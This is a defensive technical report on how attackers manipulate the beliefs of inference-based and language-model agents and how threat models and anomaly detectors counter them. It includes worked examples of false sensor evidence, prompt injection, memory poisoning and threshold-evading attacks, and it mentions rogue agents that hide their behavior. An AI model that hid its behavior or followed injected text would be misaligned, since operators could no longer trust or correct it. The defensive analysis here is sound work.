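# Threat models and anomaly detection for agents whose beliefs can be manipulated

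## Inference-based agents and attacks on their beliefs

An inference-based agent holds beliefs about the world, revises them as evidence comes in, and uses them to choose its actions. Examples include radar tracking software and controllers that estimate demand on a power grid and adjust generation to match. Agents built from language models do something looser but comparable when they read documents, tool outputs and their own stored notes and act on what they find. Because an agent's beliefs depend on evidence, an attacker who can shape that evidence can influence its actions, and may not need access to its code or passwords to do so.

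Defenders of these agents begin with a threat model, a description of what they are protecting and what an attacker knows, wants and can access. Many also use an anomaly detector, a rule that flags data or belief updates that look improbable under normal operation. The threat model and the detector both depend on how an agent turns evidence into beliefs.

### Beliefs, generative models and Bayes' rule

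In this field, a belief is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, traces this usage to neuroscientists, who read probabilities as degrees of belief that describe what an observer knows about an event rather than the event itself. Language-model agents rarely keep an explicit distribution, so for them a belief is a commitment that the agent stores or expresses and that guides its actions.

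To learn from an observation, an agent needs some account of how the hidden state of the world produces what it observes. This account is its generative model. It contains a prior, which is the belief before the observation, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. If the world changes over time, the model also has a rule for how one state follows another. Bayes' rule combines these into a posterior, the belief after the observation:

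p(s | o) = p(o | s) × p(s) / p(o)

Here s is the state and o is the observation. The prior is p(s), the likelihood is p(o | s), and the posterior is p(s | o). The model evidence, p(o), is the overall probability the model assigns to the observation.

Suppose an agent monitors a sluice gate and believes there is a 10% chance that debris has blocked it. A warning lamp lights 80% of the time when the gate is blocked and 5% of the time when it is clear. If the lamp lights, the posterior probability of a blockage is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. Sending a repair crew costs 1 unit, and leaving a blockage unattended costs 2. The expected cost of waiting is 0.2 before the lamp lights, so the agent waits. It rises to 1.28 afterwards, so the agent sends the crew. An attacker who can switch on the lamp can therefore make the agent send the crew, even though the agent's calculations are correct.

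### One update in numbers

Many quantities that agents track are continuous, and the standard tool for these is the Kalman filter, which engineers use in radar, navigation and economics. *A simple derivation of the Kalman filter* (Chiani, Petris and Win, 2026) describes each cycle as a prediction made without the new data, followed by a correction based on that data.

In this example, the filter tracks the water level behind the gate. The level drifts slowly, and its random change from one step to the next (the process noise) has a variance of 2. After the previous step, the estimate was 50, with a variance of 2.

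- **Prediction.** The best guess for the new level is still 50. Its variance is now 2 + 2 = 4, because the level may have moved.
- **Innovation.** The gauge reads 56, with a noise variance of 4. The innovation is the difference between the observation and the prediction, 56 − 50 = 6. Its variance is 4 + 4 = 8, since both the prediction and the gauge can be off.
- **Gain.** The gain is the share of the innovation that the filter accepts: 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5.
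- **Posterior.** The new estimate is 50 + 0.5 × 6 = 53, with variance (1 − 0.5) × 4 = 2.

*How to implement the Bayes' formula in the age of ML?* (2024) explains that this calculation is Bayes' rule when the prior and the noise are Gaussian. Chiani and colleagues show that the same formulas give the best linear unbiased estimate even when the noise is not Gaussian.

The variance ends at 2, where it started, so the next cycle will have the same gain and the same variances. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) describes this as the steady-state Kalman filter. The formula for the variance does not include the reading, so the filter reports the same confidence after a reading of 56 as it would after 50 or 500. An operator who watches only the stated uncertainty will therefore miss a strange observation, which shows up in the innovation instead.

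If the agent opens the gate whenever its estimate passes 52, it will open the gate after the reading of 56. If the gauge actually measured 50 and someone added 6 before the reading reached the agent, the agent would release the water because its estimate was 3 too high.

### Precision and active inference

Precision, the inverse of variance, determines how much weight a source or belief receives. In the example, the prediction and the gauge each have a precision of 1/4, so the estimate lands halfway between them, with a posterior precision of 1/2, the sum of the two. If the agent assumed a noise variance of 12 for the gauge, the gain would fall to 0.25, the estimate would be 51.5 and the gate would stay shut. With a noise variance of 1, the estimate would be 54.8. An attacker who can alter the agent's trust in the gauge can therefore change the decision without altering the reading. These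 settings are often rough. Chiani and colleagues note that engineers usually tune both noise variances empirically, sometimes from the innovations themselves.

Counting one piece of evidence twice also distorts an agent's precision. If the filter takes in the reading of 56 again as though it came from an independent gauge, the estimate moves from 53 to 54 and the variance falls from 2 to about 1.3, so the agent becomes more confident without having learned anything. Language-model agents have a version of this problem. According to *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), repeated retrieval and reuse of compromised information can reinforce false beliefs across tasks and sessions.

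Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that extends this account of perception to action, and some engineers build artificial agents on it. Its starting point is a practical difficulty with Bayes' rule: computing the model evidence means summing over every possible state, which is rarely feasible. The agent instead adjusts an approximate belief q(s) to minimize a quantity called variational free energy. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, write it as

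F = −E[log p(o | s)] + KL(q(s) ‖ p(s))

with the average E taken under q. The first term is small when the belief explains the observation well. The second is the KL divergence, a measure of how distinguishable two distributions are, and it grows as the new belief moves away from the prior. Minimizing the sum gives a belief that fits the evidence without moving further than the evidence warrants. In the Gaussian example the minimum is exactly the estimate of 53 with variance 2.

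*Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) explains that an agent can lower its free energy by changing its beliefs, changing its model or acting on the world. To choose among actions, it needs to forecast the free energy that would follow each one, and the usual forecast is expected free energy. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes this quantity as combining the drive to reduce uncertainty with the drive to reach preferred outcomes. False evidence can therefore affect both what such an agent concludes and where it looks next. Kenny, however, derives both perception and action from a single KL divergence and argues that expected free energy is unnecessary.

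Unlike the simple filter above, active inference agents can also estimate the precision of their senses as they go. Parr, Benrimoh and colleagues (2018), in *Precision and False Perceptual Inference*, simulated an agent looking around a scene with colored circles at four locations. The evidence corrected a wrong initial belief about the scene if the agent held it weakly, but if the agent was very confident, it kept the belief and lowered its estimate of how reliable the contradicting observations were. They were studying hallucination, not attacks, but their result suggests that if an attacker can first make an agent confident in a false belief, later true evidence may be less likely to correct it.

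### False evidence and break-ins

Conventional computer security deals with unauthorized access, altered programs and systems that have been taken down. An attack on an agent's beliefs may involve none of these at the agent itself. If somebody lifts the gauge's float by hand, the gauge can still send the filter a message with a valid digital signature that reports the float's height, and the filter will correctly compute a posterior from this misleading data.

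Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, attacked a simulated agent that tracks electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation. For ten consecutive hourly steps, they added 600 megawatts (MW) to the demand readings and changed nothing else. The agent's estimate drifted by up to 490 MW from its course without the attack, or about 0.9% of grid capacity, and recovered within three steps once the false readings stopped. Throughout the attack, the agent weighed each reading against its prior expectation, as designed. Three language models explaining the agent's actions to a human operator produced 30 explanations during the attack and did not flag a problem in any of them. The result shows that a working filter can carry a false signal into an agent's belief, but a single run with one size of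 offset can't show how the drift grows with the attack.

An attack that uses false evidence can also involve a break-in. Raval and colleagues assume an attacker who can write to the stream of readings, perhaps through a compromised sensor or an intercepted link. Getting that access may well require a break-in somewhere other than the agent, which itself stays intact, so an inspection of its code would find nothing wrong.

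An agent can also form false beliefs from the labels and feedback it learns from. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (2026) describes an agent that sorts security alerts. If real intrusions are mislabeled as false alarms in its logs, the agent may start suppressing genuine alerts.

### From human minds to machines

"Cognitive security" is now a common name for protection against this kind of manipulation, though its early users were thinking of people. Rand Waltzman proposed a center for cognitive security in 2015 and described the field as concerned with influence over large groups of people online. In 2017, as a scientist at the RAND Corporation, he explained the idea to American senators in testimony printed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 115-426*. He contrasted an ordinary denial-of-service attack, which floods a server until it fails, with an episode in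 Russia in 2011, when opposition protesters were organizing through a Twitter hashtag. Pro-government forces filled the hashtag with automated junk messages at a rate of ten per second. Twitter kept running, but the people who needed the protesters' instructions could no longer find them.

Many definitions of cognitive security still cover only human minds. The European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS, 2025) defines it as the protection of human perception and decision-making from external manipulation, and traces the concept to military discussions of "cognitive warfare" in NATO circles. *Defining Comprehensive Cognitive Security in the Digital Era*, a literature review in the *Journal of Information Warfare*, also limits its definition to human cognition.

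Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems*, found that the meaning of "cognitive security" has shifted. A 2019 paper used the term for the application of cognitive processes to cybersecurity, while a 2025 paper emphasized self-learning AI systems. Another 2025 definition, "the state of having trusted boundaries protecting cognitive assets", covers both humans and machines. Allred and colleagues object that such broad definitions give researchers little to measure.

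Some authors apply both the name and the methods of human cognitive security to AI. *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) begins with a trial in which 151 people took a short lesson in thinking first and verifying always, which improved their cognitive security by 7.9% on the trial's measure. The paper then adapts the lesson into guardrails for language models. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025) uses "cognitive cybersecurity" for threats to how AI systems synthesize knowledge, keep track of context and reach decisions.

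The analogy with people is partly mathematical. In *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework*, Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2026) modeled human judgment with Bayes' rule. In their model, a source that a person has dismissed has a flat likelihood, which leaves the posterior equal to the prior. This corresponds to a gauge with zero precision in the filter. They also reproduced the illusory truth effect, in which people rate repeated statements as truer, by making each posterior the prior for the next repetition. This is close to the double counting described above. People and language models may still fail for different reasons, and a defense that helps one may do little for the other. Below, cognitive security means protecting the beliefs and reasoning of any agent, human or artificial, from manipulation.

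### Four explanations for one reading

A surprising observation need not be an attack. The reading of 56 has at least four possible explanations:

- **Noise.** The level is still about 50, and the gauge has scattered high, as it sometimes does.
- **A fault.** The gauge has slipped on its mount and now reads 6 too high.
- **A real change.** Someone has released water upstream, and the level really is 56.
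- **An attack.** Someone has lifted the float because they want the gate to open.

Waiting for more readings helps when the cause is noise. If the next two readings are 50, the estimate falls from 53 to 51.5 and then to 50.75, close to the true value. In the other cases, the gauge may keep reading 56, and the estimate then rises from 53 to 54.5 and 55.25 while the innovation shrinks from 6 to 3 to 1.5. This is the correct response to a real change, but after a fault or an attack each step moves the estimate further from the truth, and the shrinking innovation makes the situation look more normal.

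A detector that receives only the gauge readings gets identical numbers in all three of these cases, so no threshold will separate them. It needs information from another source. A second gauge could distinguish a real rise in the water from a false reading, if the attacker cannot also reach that gauge. It would not show whether the first gauge was broken or tampered with, and to find that out an operator might need a maintenance record or a site visit. Language-model agents face a messier version of the same ambiguity. A web page reporting that a supplier has closed may be true, mistaken, outdated or planted.

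Engineers have good reason to distinguish faults from attacks, even when the two produce similar data. *An Introduction of System-Scientific Approaches to Cognitive Security* (2023) makes this distinction for systems that combine people and machines. It uses "cognitive reliability" for keeping such a system working through uncertainty, disturbance and error, and "cognitive security" for withstanding attacks. Unlike a faulty gauge, an attacker can choose the size, direction and timing of a false reading, and can change them after learning how the detector works. Records of past faults are therefore a poor guide to what an attack will look like.

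### False alarms and missed detections

Any detector that relies on improbability will sometimes raise an alarm when there is no attack (a false alarm) and sometimes fail to raise one when there is (a missed detection). The simplest detector for the filter raises an alarm whenever the innovation exceeds some limit in either direction. The innovation has a variance of 8, so its standard deviation is about 2.83, and the reading of 56 lies 2.1 standard deviations from the prediction. If the noise is Gaussian, about 3.4% of readings taken when there is no attack deviate at least that much.

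The table gives the error rates for three limits, assuming one reading per hour and an attacker who adds a fixed amount to a single reading.

| Alarm limit (size of innovation) | False alarm rate | False alarms per year | Chance of missing an added 6 | Chance of missing an added 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations (5.7) | 4.6% | about 400 | 45% | 1% |
| 3 standard deviations (8.5) | 0.27% | about 24 | 81% | 11% |
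| 4 standard deviations (11.3) | 0.006% | about 1 every two years | 97% | 40% |

Raising the limit cuts false alarms but lets more attacks through. With the same data and the same test, an operator can only choose a point along this trade-off. A better sensor or an independent source of evidence can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks.

Choosing the limit is harder because attacks are rare. Suppose an attacker adds 6 to one reading in every 10,000. With the limit at 2 standard deviations, Bayes' rule implies that only about one alarm in 830 would come from an attack. Operators who investigate hundreds of false alarms will be tempted to raise the limit, which lets an attacker change readings by more without setting off an alarm.

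Raval and colleagues chose an offset of 600 MW, about one and a half times the agent's average forecast error of 403 MW in normal operation. They reasoned that an offset far below the average error would be lost in ordinary error and that one far above it would trip any threshold. They did not test this with a threshold detector, and the result would have depended heavily on how the detector's limits were set. The agent's own model puts the standard deviation of sensor noise at only 2 MW, so a detector calibrated on the model rather than on the agent's actual errors would probably have raised an alarm at almost every normal reading.

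## How threat models for belief manipulation are built

Defenders need a threat model before they can choose a detector, because a check that exposes one attacker may be useless against another with wider access. For an agent that acts on beliefs, defenders first identify what an attacker might want to change (the assets) and the routes to it (the channels). They then describe the attacker and decide what counts as harm. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which covers 274 papers, also includes the components that the system trusts.

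An invented agent that helps balance a small island's electricity supply can illustrate each step. The island has four districts, each with one meter, and forecast demand is 25 megawatts (MW) per district, or 100 MW in all. Automatic controls at the power plants match output to demand from second to second. Every 15 minutes, the agent combines the forecast with the four meter readings to estimate total demand, and it starts a backup plant if the estimate exceeds 105 MW. The grid company pays the plant's owner for each start. The agent also reads notices about factories' planned changes in demand, takes advice from a second agent that predicts the weather, and keeps notes for later use.

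Weather shifts demand by the same amount in all four districts, with a standard deviation of 1 MW, and each meter has an independent error with the same standard deviation. The forecast total therefore has a variance of 16, and the sum of the readings has a noise variance of 4. The gain is 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.8, so the agent moves its estimate of total demand from the forecast by 80% of the difference between the summed readings and the forecast.

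### Assets and channels

Security engineers often begin a threat model with a data flow diagram. It shows where data enters a system, where the system stores it, and where it crosses a trust boundary, the line between parts the defender trusts and parts an attacker may influence. For an agent's beliefs, the assets to protect include every input to Bayes' rule, along with the agent's memory, its goals and its trust in other agents.

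| Asset | In the island agent | Channels that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The four meter readings | The meters, and the hub that collects their readings |
| Prior | The forecast of 100 MW | Factory notices, and the past readings from which the agent learns |
| Likelihood | The assumption that a meter shows true demand plus a small random error | Calibration records and software updates |
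| Precision | The error variance of 1 for each meter | Maintenance reports, or recent readings if the agent estimates precision from them |
| Memory | Notes such as "the northern meter reads low" | Any message or document that the agent can save |
| Goals | Meeting demand at low cost, and the 105 MW rule | Operators' instructions, and text that the agent mistakes for them |
| Trust in other agents | The weight on the weather agent's advice | That agent's messages, identity and record of accuracy |

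The goals of language-model agents are vulnerable because instructions and data both reach the model as text. An attacker can hide an instruction in a document and wait for the agent to read and follow it, which is called prompt injection. If the agent has memory, the attack can take effect later. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), from the software security community project OWASP, identifies the central problem as an agent that carries untrusted input forward after processing it. If the island agent saves a false note in March, the note can change a decision in June, long after the attacker has lost access.

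A table of assets may not show how they affect one another. For example, a month of false meter readings could alter the agent's observations, the forecast it learns from them and its estimate of the meters' precision. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) criticizes lists of isolated components for this reason and argues that the most dangerous threats often arise where components interact, such as when a bad retrieval misleads the planner. A defender should therefore trace each false input to the action it could cause.

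### The attacker

Shahriar and colleagues sort attackers by what they know about the model. An attacker with black-box access can only send queries and watch the outputs. Gray-box access adds partial knowledge, such as the agent's instructions, and white-box access includes the model's weights. Shahriar and colleagues found that most attacks in the literature succeed with black-box access, so keeping these details secret offers little protection, although researchers may be less likely to publish failed attacks.

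An attacker who targets beliefs also benefits from knowing the forecast, the gain and the alarm limits. The owner of the backup plant could read the 105 MW rule in the contract, watch when the plant starts, and work out roughly how the agent weighs its readings.

An attacker can gain access to an agent in ways that have little to do with its model. Shahriar and colleagues list writing to its memory, publishing content it will retrieve, controlling one of its tools and messaging it as another agent. On the island, the important difference is between an attacker who can reach one meter and one who can reach the hub. The attacker's budget sets how many channels they can use, how far they can push each one and for how long.

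An attacker's aim determines how stealthy the attack must be. A saboteur who wants a single blackout may not care if an alarm sounds a minute later, but an owner who hopes to collect extra payments every week has to keep the alarms at their normal level.

A good threat model also lists what the attacker cannot do, because every guarantee depends on those limits. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that delegate tasks to one another, treats model outputs, retrieved documents, tool outputs and other agents' messages as untrusted. It assumes that the attacker cannot compromise the infrastructure that enforces policy, forge signatures or operate across sessions. This last assumption rules out an attacker who plants a note in one session for use in another, so a defender worried about memory would need a different model. The paper also names the mechanism behind each guarantee. One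 guarantee is that no action outside an agent's permitted scope will run. This would not stop the island agent from starting the backup plant for a false reason, because starting the plant is within its scope.

### What counts as harm

An attack can give an agent a wrong belief, cause a wrong action or destroy confidence in the agent, and one of these can happen without the others. Suppose demand is 100 MW and an attacker adds 4 MW to the readings. The agent's estimate rises from 100 to 103.2 MW, but the backup plant stays off. Now suppose demand is 104 MW and the attacker adds 3 MW. The estimate rises from 103.2 to 105.6 MW, and the plant starts. The second attack costs the grid company money even though it shifts the agent's belief by less (2.4 MW instead of 3.2 MW), so a defender who ranked attacks by how far they shift the belief would put these two in the wrong order.

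Counting only wrong actions also has a drawback, because an agent that learns its next forecast from its past estimates can carry the initially harmless 3.2 MW error into the prior for a later decision.

An attacker can destroy confidence without making the agent believe anything in particular. If one meter's readings jump between 10 and 40 MW, the agent may stop trusting it and rely on the forecast, or the engineers may switch the agent off. If the attacker sets off false alarms, the people watching the detector may likewise learn to ignore it.

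### One attack from start to finish

The owner of the backup plant wants the agent to start it when the island does not need it. On a day when demand is 100 MW, the readings must rise by more than 6.25 MW in total to push the estimate past 105 MW. The owner adds 8 MW to the readings, which raises the estimate to 106.4 MW. The innovation for the total has a standard deviation of 4.5 MW (the square root of 16 + 4), so a difference of 8 MW is within a limit of 2 standard deviations and raises no alarm.

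If the owner can reach only one meter, that meter shows 33 MW while the others show about 25 MW. The gap between one meter and the average of the other three normally has a standard deviation of about 1.2 MW. This variation comes only from meter errors, because weather moves all four districts together and cancels out. A gap of 8 MW is almost 7 standard deviations, so engineers who monitor the gap will notice at once.

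An owner with access to the hub can instead add 2 MW to each reading, so the meters still agree with one another. The engineers then need evidence from outside the metering network. If we ignore line losses, the plants produce as much power as customers use while the grid's frequency is steady. Suppose separate meters at the plants measure total output with a standard deviation of 1 MW. The difference between metered demand and plant output then normally has a standard deviation of 2.2 MW, so a discrepancy of 8 MW is 3.6 standard deviations.

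The owner can adapt by waiting for evenings when demand is 104 MW, when adding only 3 MW is enough. The discrepancy then falls to 1.3 standard deviations, which doesn't trigger the alarm. But if the owner does this on 20 evenings, and the meters' errors are independent from one evening to the next, the average discrepancy will be 6 times its own standard deviation. A badly calibrated meter could produce the same average, but its error would appear at every level of demand, while the owner's interference appears only when the estimate is close to 105 MW. Engineers could use this difference to tell the two apart, unless the owner also adds small amounts on other evenings.

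Digital signatures would help with only part of this. Schneier on Security's *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* recommends authenticating data sources, signing sensor data and using diverse input channels that can check one another. If each meter signs its own readings, the hub cannot alter them without detection. Signatures don't reveal tampering with the sensor inside the meter, but the comparison with plant output works against both kinds of tampering.

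The table below applies the same reasoning to the island agent's other channels.

| Threat | Observable sign | Defense | Assumption it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One meter reads too high | It disagrees with the other three | Compare the meters | The attacker cannot reach the other meters |
| The hub raises every reading | Metered demand exceeds plant output | Compare demand with output | The attacker cannot reach the plants' meters |
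| Small additions on chosen evenings | The discrepancy appears only near 105 MW | Keep long records and sort them by demand | Honest errors do not depend on demand in the same way |
| Slow changes that retrain the forecast | The forecast drifts away from an older copy | Keep a copy that the agent cannot update | Real demand has not changed as much |
| A false note in memory | No maintenance record supports the note | Store the source of every note and check it | The maintenance records are honest |
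| Selected factory notices | Increases greatly outnumber decreases | Get the notices from a complete register | Such a register exists and the attacker cannot edit it |
| A false weather agent | The message has no valid signature | Verify identity before using advice | The real agent is honest and its key is secret |
| Text that changes the 105 MW rule | The rule changes without an operator's approval | Keep the rule where text from outside cannot alter it | The approval system is intact |

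### STRIDE and selective truth

A defender who builds such a table from scratch may forget a row, so security engineers also use ready-made lists of threats. One of the best known is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft in 1999. Its name is an acronym for six kinds of threat, each of which violates a property a secure system should have. Spoofing violates authenticity, tampering violates integrity, and repudiation (denying an action one took) violates non-repudiability. Information disclosure violates confidentiality, denial of service violates availability, and elevation of privilege violates authorization.

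Much of the island table fits this scheme. The false weather agent is a case of spoofing, and changing the readings at the hub is tampering. The selected factory notices are harder to classify.

Suppose ten factories announce changes on their own websites. Five will each use 1 MW more and five will each use 1 MW less, so total demand will stay the same. The plant's owner sends the agent a digest with only the five increases. If the agent treats the digest as complete, it raises its forecast by 5 MW, to 105 MW. Once the changes take effect, accurate readings will bring the estimate back to 101 MW, so the digest does the most damage to decisions the agent makes before then.

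The owner has used their own name, altered nothing and sent only true statements through a channel they have permission to use. An analyst could call the omission tampering with the evidence as a whole, or denial of service for the missing notices, but neither label leads to a useful check. Every notice in the digest could carry a valid signature. The agent needs a belief about how the sender chose which notices to include, and STRIDE has no category for that.

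### The Cognitive Integrity Framework

Some recent frameworks start from the agent's beliefs instead of the properties of its data. The *Cognitive Integrity Framework*, for example, deals with systems in which agents delegate to other agents and so form beliefs about one another's beliefs. It appeared in January 2026 as the first of three planned parts, and the Active Inference Institute's *January 2026 Newsletter* (2026) credits it to Daniel Friedman, one of the institute's directors.

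The framework orders adversaries into five classes, Ω1 to Ω5: external, peripheral, agent-level, coordination and systemic. On the island, these might be someone who sends notices, someone who controls a meter, someone who has taken over the weather agent, someone who manipulates the messages between agents, and someone who can influence the whole arrangement at once. According to the framework, each class is more capable and harder to detect than the one before. The ordering is a useful starting point, but the example suggests exceptions. An outsider who sends a selective digest leaves no altered message to find, while an attacker inside the weather agent may leave traces in its logs.

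In the framework, delegated trust shrinks exponentially with each handover, in proportion to δ^d, where d is the number of delegations and δ is below 1. With δ = 0.8, a source one step away can have at most 80% of full trust, and a source three steps away at most 51%. This prevents an agent from gaining trust by passing its claims through a chain of respectable intermediaries. However, distance is only a rough guide to honesty. A compromised source one step away can still have up to 80% of full trust, while an accurate source three steps away loses almost half its weight. The decay also doesn't prevent double counting by itself, since several nearby agents may repeat the same false claim. The receiving agent has to know where each claim began to prevent this, and the framework includes provenance tracking as a separate defense.

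Its other defenses are cognitive firewalls, belief sandboxing, behavioral tripwires and Byzantine consensus. Byzantine consensus is an established method for reaching agreement when some participants are faulty or lying, and classical versions tolerate fewer than a third of the participants behaving this way. The framework extends the method to agents that seem to work normally but hold corrupted beliefs. If all the agents read the same false weather report, a third or more could easily come to believe it, and adding more agents that read it will not help.

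### Combining detectors

The framework also has theorems for combining detectors in series and in parallel, with bounds that multiply the detectors' individual rates. Multiplication is easy to check in a small case. Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of attacks, and the operator investigates whenever either one raises an alarm. The pair misses an attack only if both detectors miss it:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A misses)

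If detectors A and B each catch 90% of attacks and their errors are independent, B misses 10% of the attacks that A misses, so the pair misses 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% and catches 99%. If B misses half of what A misses, the pair catches 95%. If both miss exactly the same attacks, the pair catches 90%, no more than either does alone.

Combining detectors this way also adds false alarms. If each raises a false alarm 5% of the time, independently of the other, the pair does so 9.75% of the time. The operator could respond only when both detectors raise an alarm, which cuts false alarms to 0.25%, but then the pair catches only 81% of attacks.

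Whether detectors fail independently depends on the attack as well as on the detectors. On the island, the comparison between meters and the comparison with plant output use different evidence, and both respond to an 8 MW error at a single meter. When the attacker controls the hub and adds the same amount to each reading, the comparison between meters raises only its usual false alarms. Multiplying rates from a test on single meters would therefore greatly overstate detection of the hub attack. An adaptive attacker makes this worse by searching for attacks that both detectors miss. Defenders should measure how often the detectors fail together on each class of attack, instead of calculating it from their separate scores.

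The framework also describes a trade-off between an attack's stealth and its impact, which control theorists have studied for longer. These results are all about the framework's own definitions. Part 1 leaves "computational validation and implementation" to part 2 and gives an identifier for it, but reports none of its results. Part 2 would need to show that real agents update their trust roughly as the theory describes, and that detectors keep their combined rates against attackers who know about them. A simulation built on the framework's own assumptions could check the mathematics and the code, but could not show either of these things.

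### 4C and CIA+TA

*Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* proposes the 4C framework, which divides the security of multi-agent systems into four layers. Core covers an agent's software, memory, tools and permissions. Connection covers how agents communicate and decide whom to trust. Cognition covers beliefs, goals and plans, and Compliance covers ethical, legal and institutional limits.

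The paper illustrates these layers with a team of agents that responds to computer intrusions. If an attacker plants a note that a compromised machine "is already isolated", the team may repeatedly dismiss valid warnings about it. In another example, one agent misreads a pattern in the logs and other agents repeat its summary until it looks like a consensus. This can happen without an attacker, so a defender who finds a false consensus still has to work out whether anyone caused it. The argument for 4C relies on examples like these and on an analogy with human societies, which can suggest neglected threats but cannot show how well a safeguard works.

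*CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* is supported by more data. It adds trust (validating claims to knowledge) and autonomy (preserving human agency) to the traditional triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The selective digest would fit more clearly in this framework than in STRIDE, because the problem with the digest is what it leads the agent to conclude.

The paper also lists seven vulnerabilities and scores each one. It multiplies an attack's success rate at a fixed budget by its impact and by a modifier for the type of model, then rescales the results to a range of 0 to 10. A second formula reduces the score according to how well a countermeasure works.

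The ranking mostly reflects success rates, because the paper sets impact to 1 for every vulnerability and the modifiers are all close to 1. The rescaling also gives the lowest-ranked vulnerability a score of 0. Here that is identity confusion, in which an attacker persuades a model to adopt a role with different permissions. These attacks had a median success rate of about 22%, so a score of 0 does not mean there is no risk. Adding a weaker attack to the list would raise the score for identity confusion, even if the models stayed the same.

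The success rate also depends heavily on how much drift a case must show to count as a success. For context poisoning, in which biased information accumulates over a conversation, the paper reports a median success rate of 87% but an average drift per turn near zero.

As validation, the paper cites the study of 151 people described earlier and 12,180 trials on seven AI architectures. The study of people provides little evidence on whether the risk scores are right for machines. The trials are more relevant. Their most useful finding is that the same countermeasures cut a vulnerability by as much as 96% in some cases and increased it by as much as 135% in others. When attackers inserted false claims into the context, the median countermeasure raised the risk score from 5.21 to 6.87. The trials did not test attacks through a retrieval system, one of the main routes into an agent's memory.

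### The OWASP list for agentic applications

OWASP's list is the most widely reviewed of these. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced it that December in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, after hundreds of contributors and a review board with members from government, industry and research institutes had commented on it. The table combines their account with short definitions from TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*.

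| Entry | What goes wrong | Incident named in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Malicious content changes an agent's objectives or decisions | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | An agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | An agent leaks or misuses credentials | None |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Compromised tools or plugins alter an agent's behavior | GitHub MCP exploit |
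| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | An agent runs unsafe code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted content affects behavior long afterwards | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | False messages misdirect groups of agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | False signals spread through automated systems | None |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Persuasive explanations lead people to approve harmful actions | None |
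| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent conceals its behavior or acts on misaligned aims | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten entries "are not theoretical risks". Their announcement supports this for six entries by naming an incident for each. Three of the other four concern false messages, false signals and misplaced human trust, which are central to belief manipulation. Incidents of these three kinds may be rarer, or just harder to recognize, since a false belief need not break the system.

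### Coverage, likelihood and proof

Frameworks are good at exposing gaps in coverage. A defender who goes through the OWASP list with the island agent in mind might notice that the first version of the threat table had no row for engineers who approve a bad decision because the agent explained it well. Shahriar and colleagues found similar gaps across the field when they matched defenses to attacks. Most defenses in their survey deal with injection, and fewer address poisoning or agent manipulation. Most also act before the model processes its input, and a minority monitor afterwards.

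A shared vocabulary helps teams compare notes, but the frameworks classify the same threats differently. The 4C framework puts memory poisoning in its Core layer, with software and permissions. Zhang and colleagues put memory corruption in the first of their three levels, which covers an agent's reasoning; the higher levels cover its actions and groups of agents. OWASP gives memory its own entry. Two companies could therefore report the same incident under different headings, and anyone adding up such reports would have to reconcile them first. The *Cognitive Integrity Framework* claims to cover the whole OWASP list, but this means only that each entry has a place in its formal model, not that the framework's defenses stop each threat.

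None of these lists gives the probability that a particular agent will be attacked. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reported that prompt injection kept first place on OWASP's separate list for language-model applications even though few incidents had occurred. That ranking may be sensible if the possible damage is great, but a company cannot use it to estimate how likely an attack is. The CIA+TA scores have the same limitation because they measure how often attempted attacks succeed and leave out the frequency of attempts.

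*Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) lists controls and warning signs for each entry in the Top 10. One control, for example, is to keep an agent's instructions separate from outside data to prevent goal hijacking. To find out how much such a control helps, a defender has to attack the agent with and without it, using an attacker who knows it is there, and count the wrong beliefs, wrong actions and false alarms in each case. Trent also cites May 2026 guidance from cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which advises organizations to begin with low-risk tasks and to assume that agents will behave unexpectedly until evaluation methods mature.

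## Mathematical analysis of how a correct Bayesian reasoner can be steered

The digest of factory notices misled the island agent even though every notice was true and the agent updated correctly on what it saw. Statisticians and economists have worked out how far an attacker can shift a Bayesian agent's beliefs this way. Statisticians mostly study attackers who remove or repeat records, while economists study people who choose which tests to run and which results to show.

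### Deleting true records

Suppose the island also has a battery that is supposed to deliver power on request. The agent has records of 20 requests, and the battery met 12 of them. The agent starts with a uniform prior, under which every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and it renews the battery's contract if the posterior mean is at least 0.55. With this prior, the posterior mean is

(successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

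which here is 13/22, or 0.59, so the agent renews.

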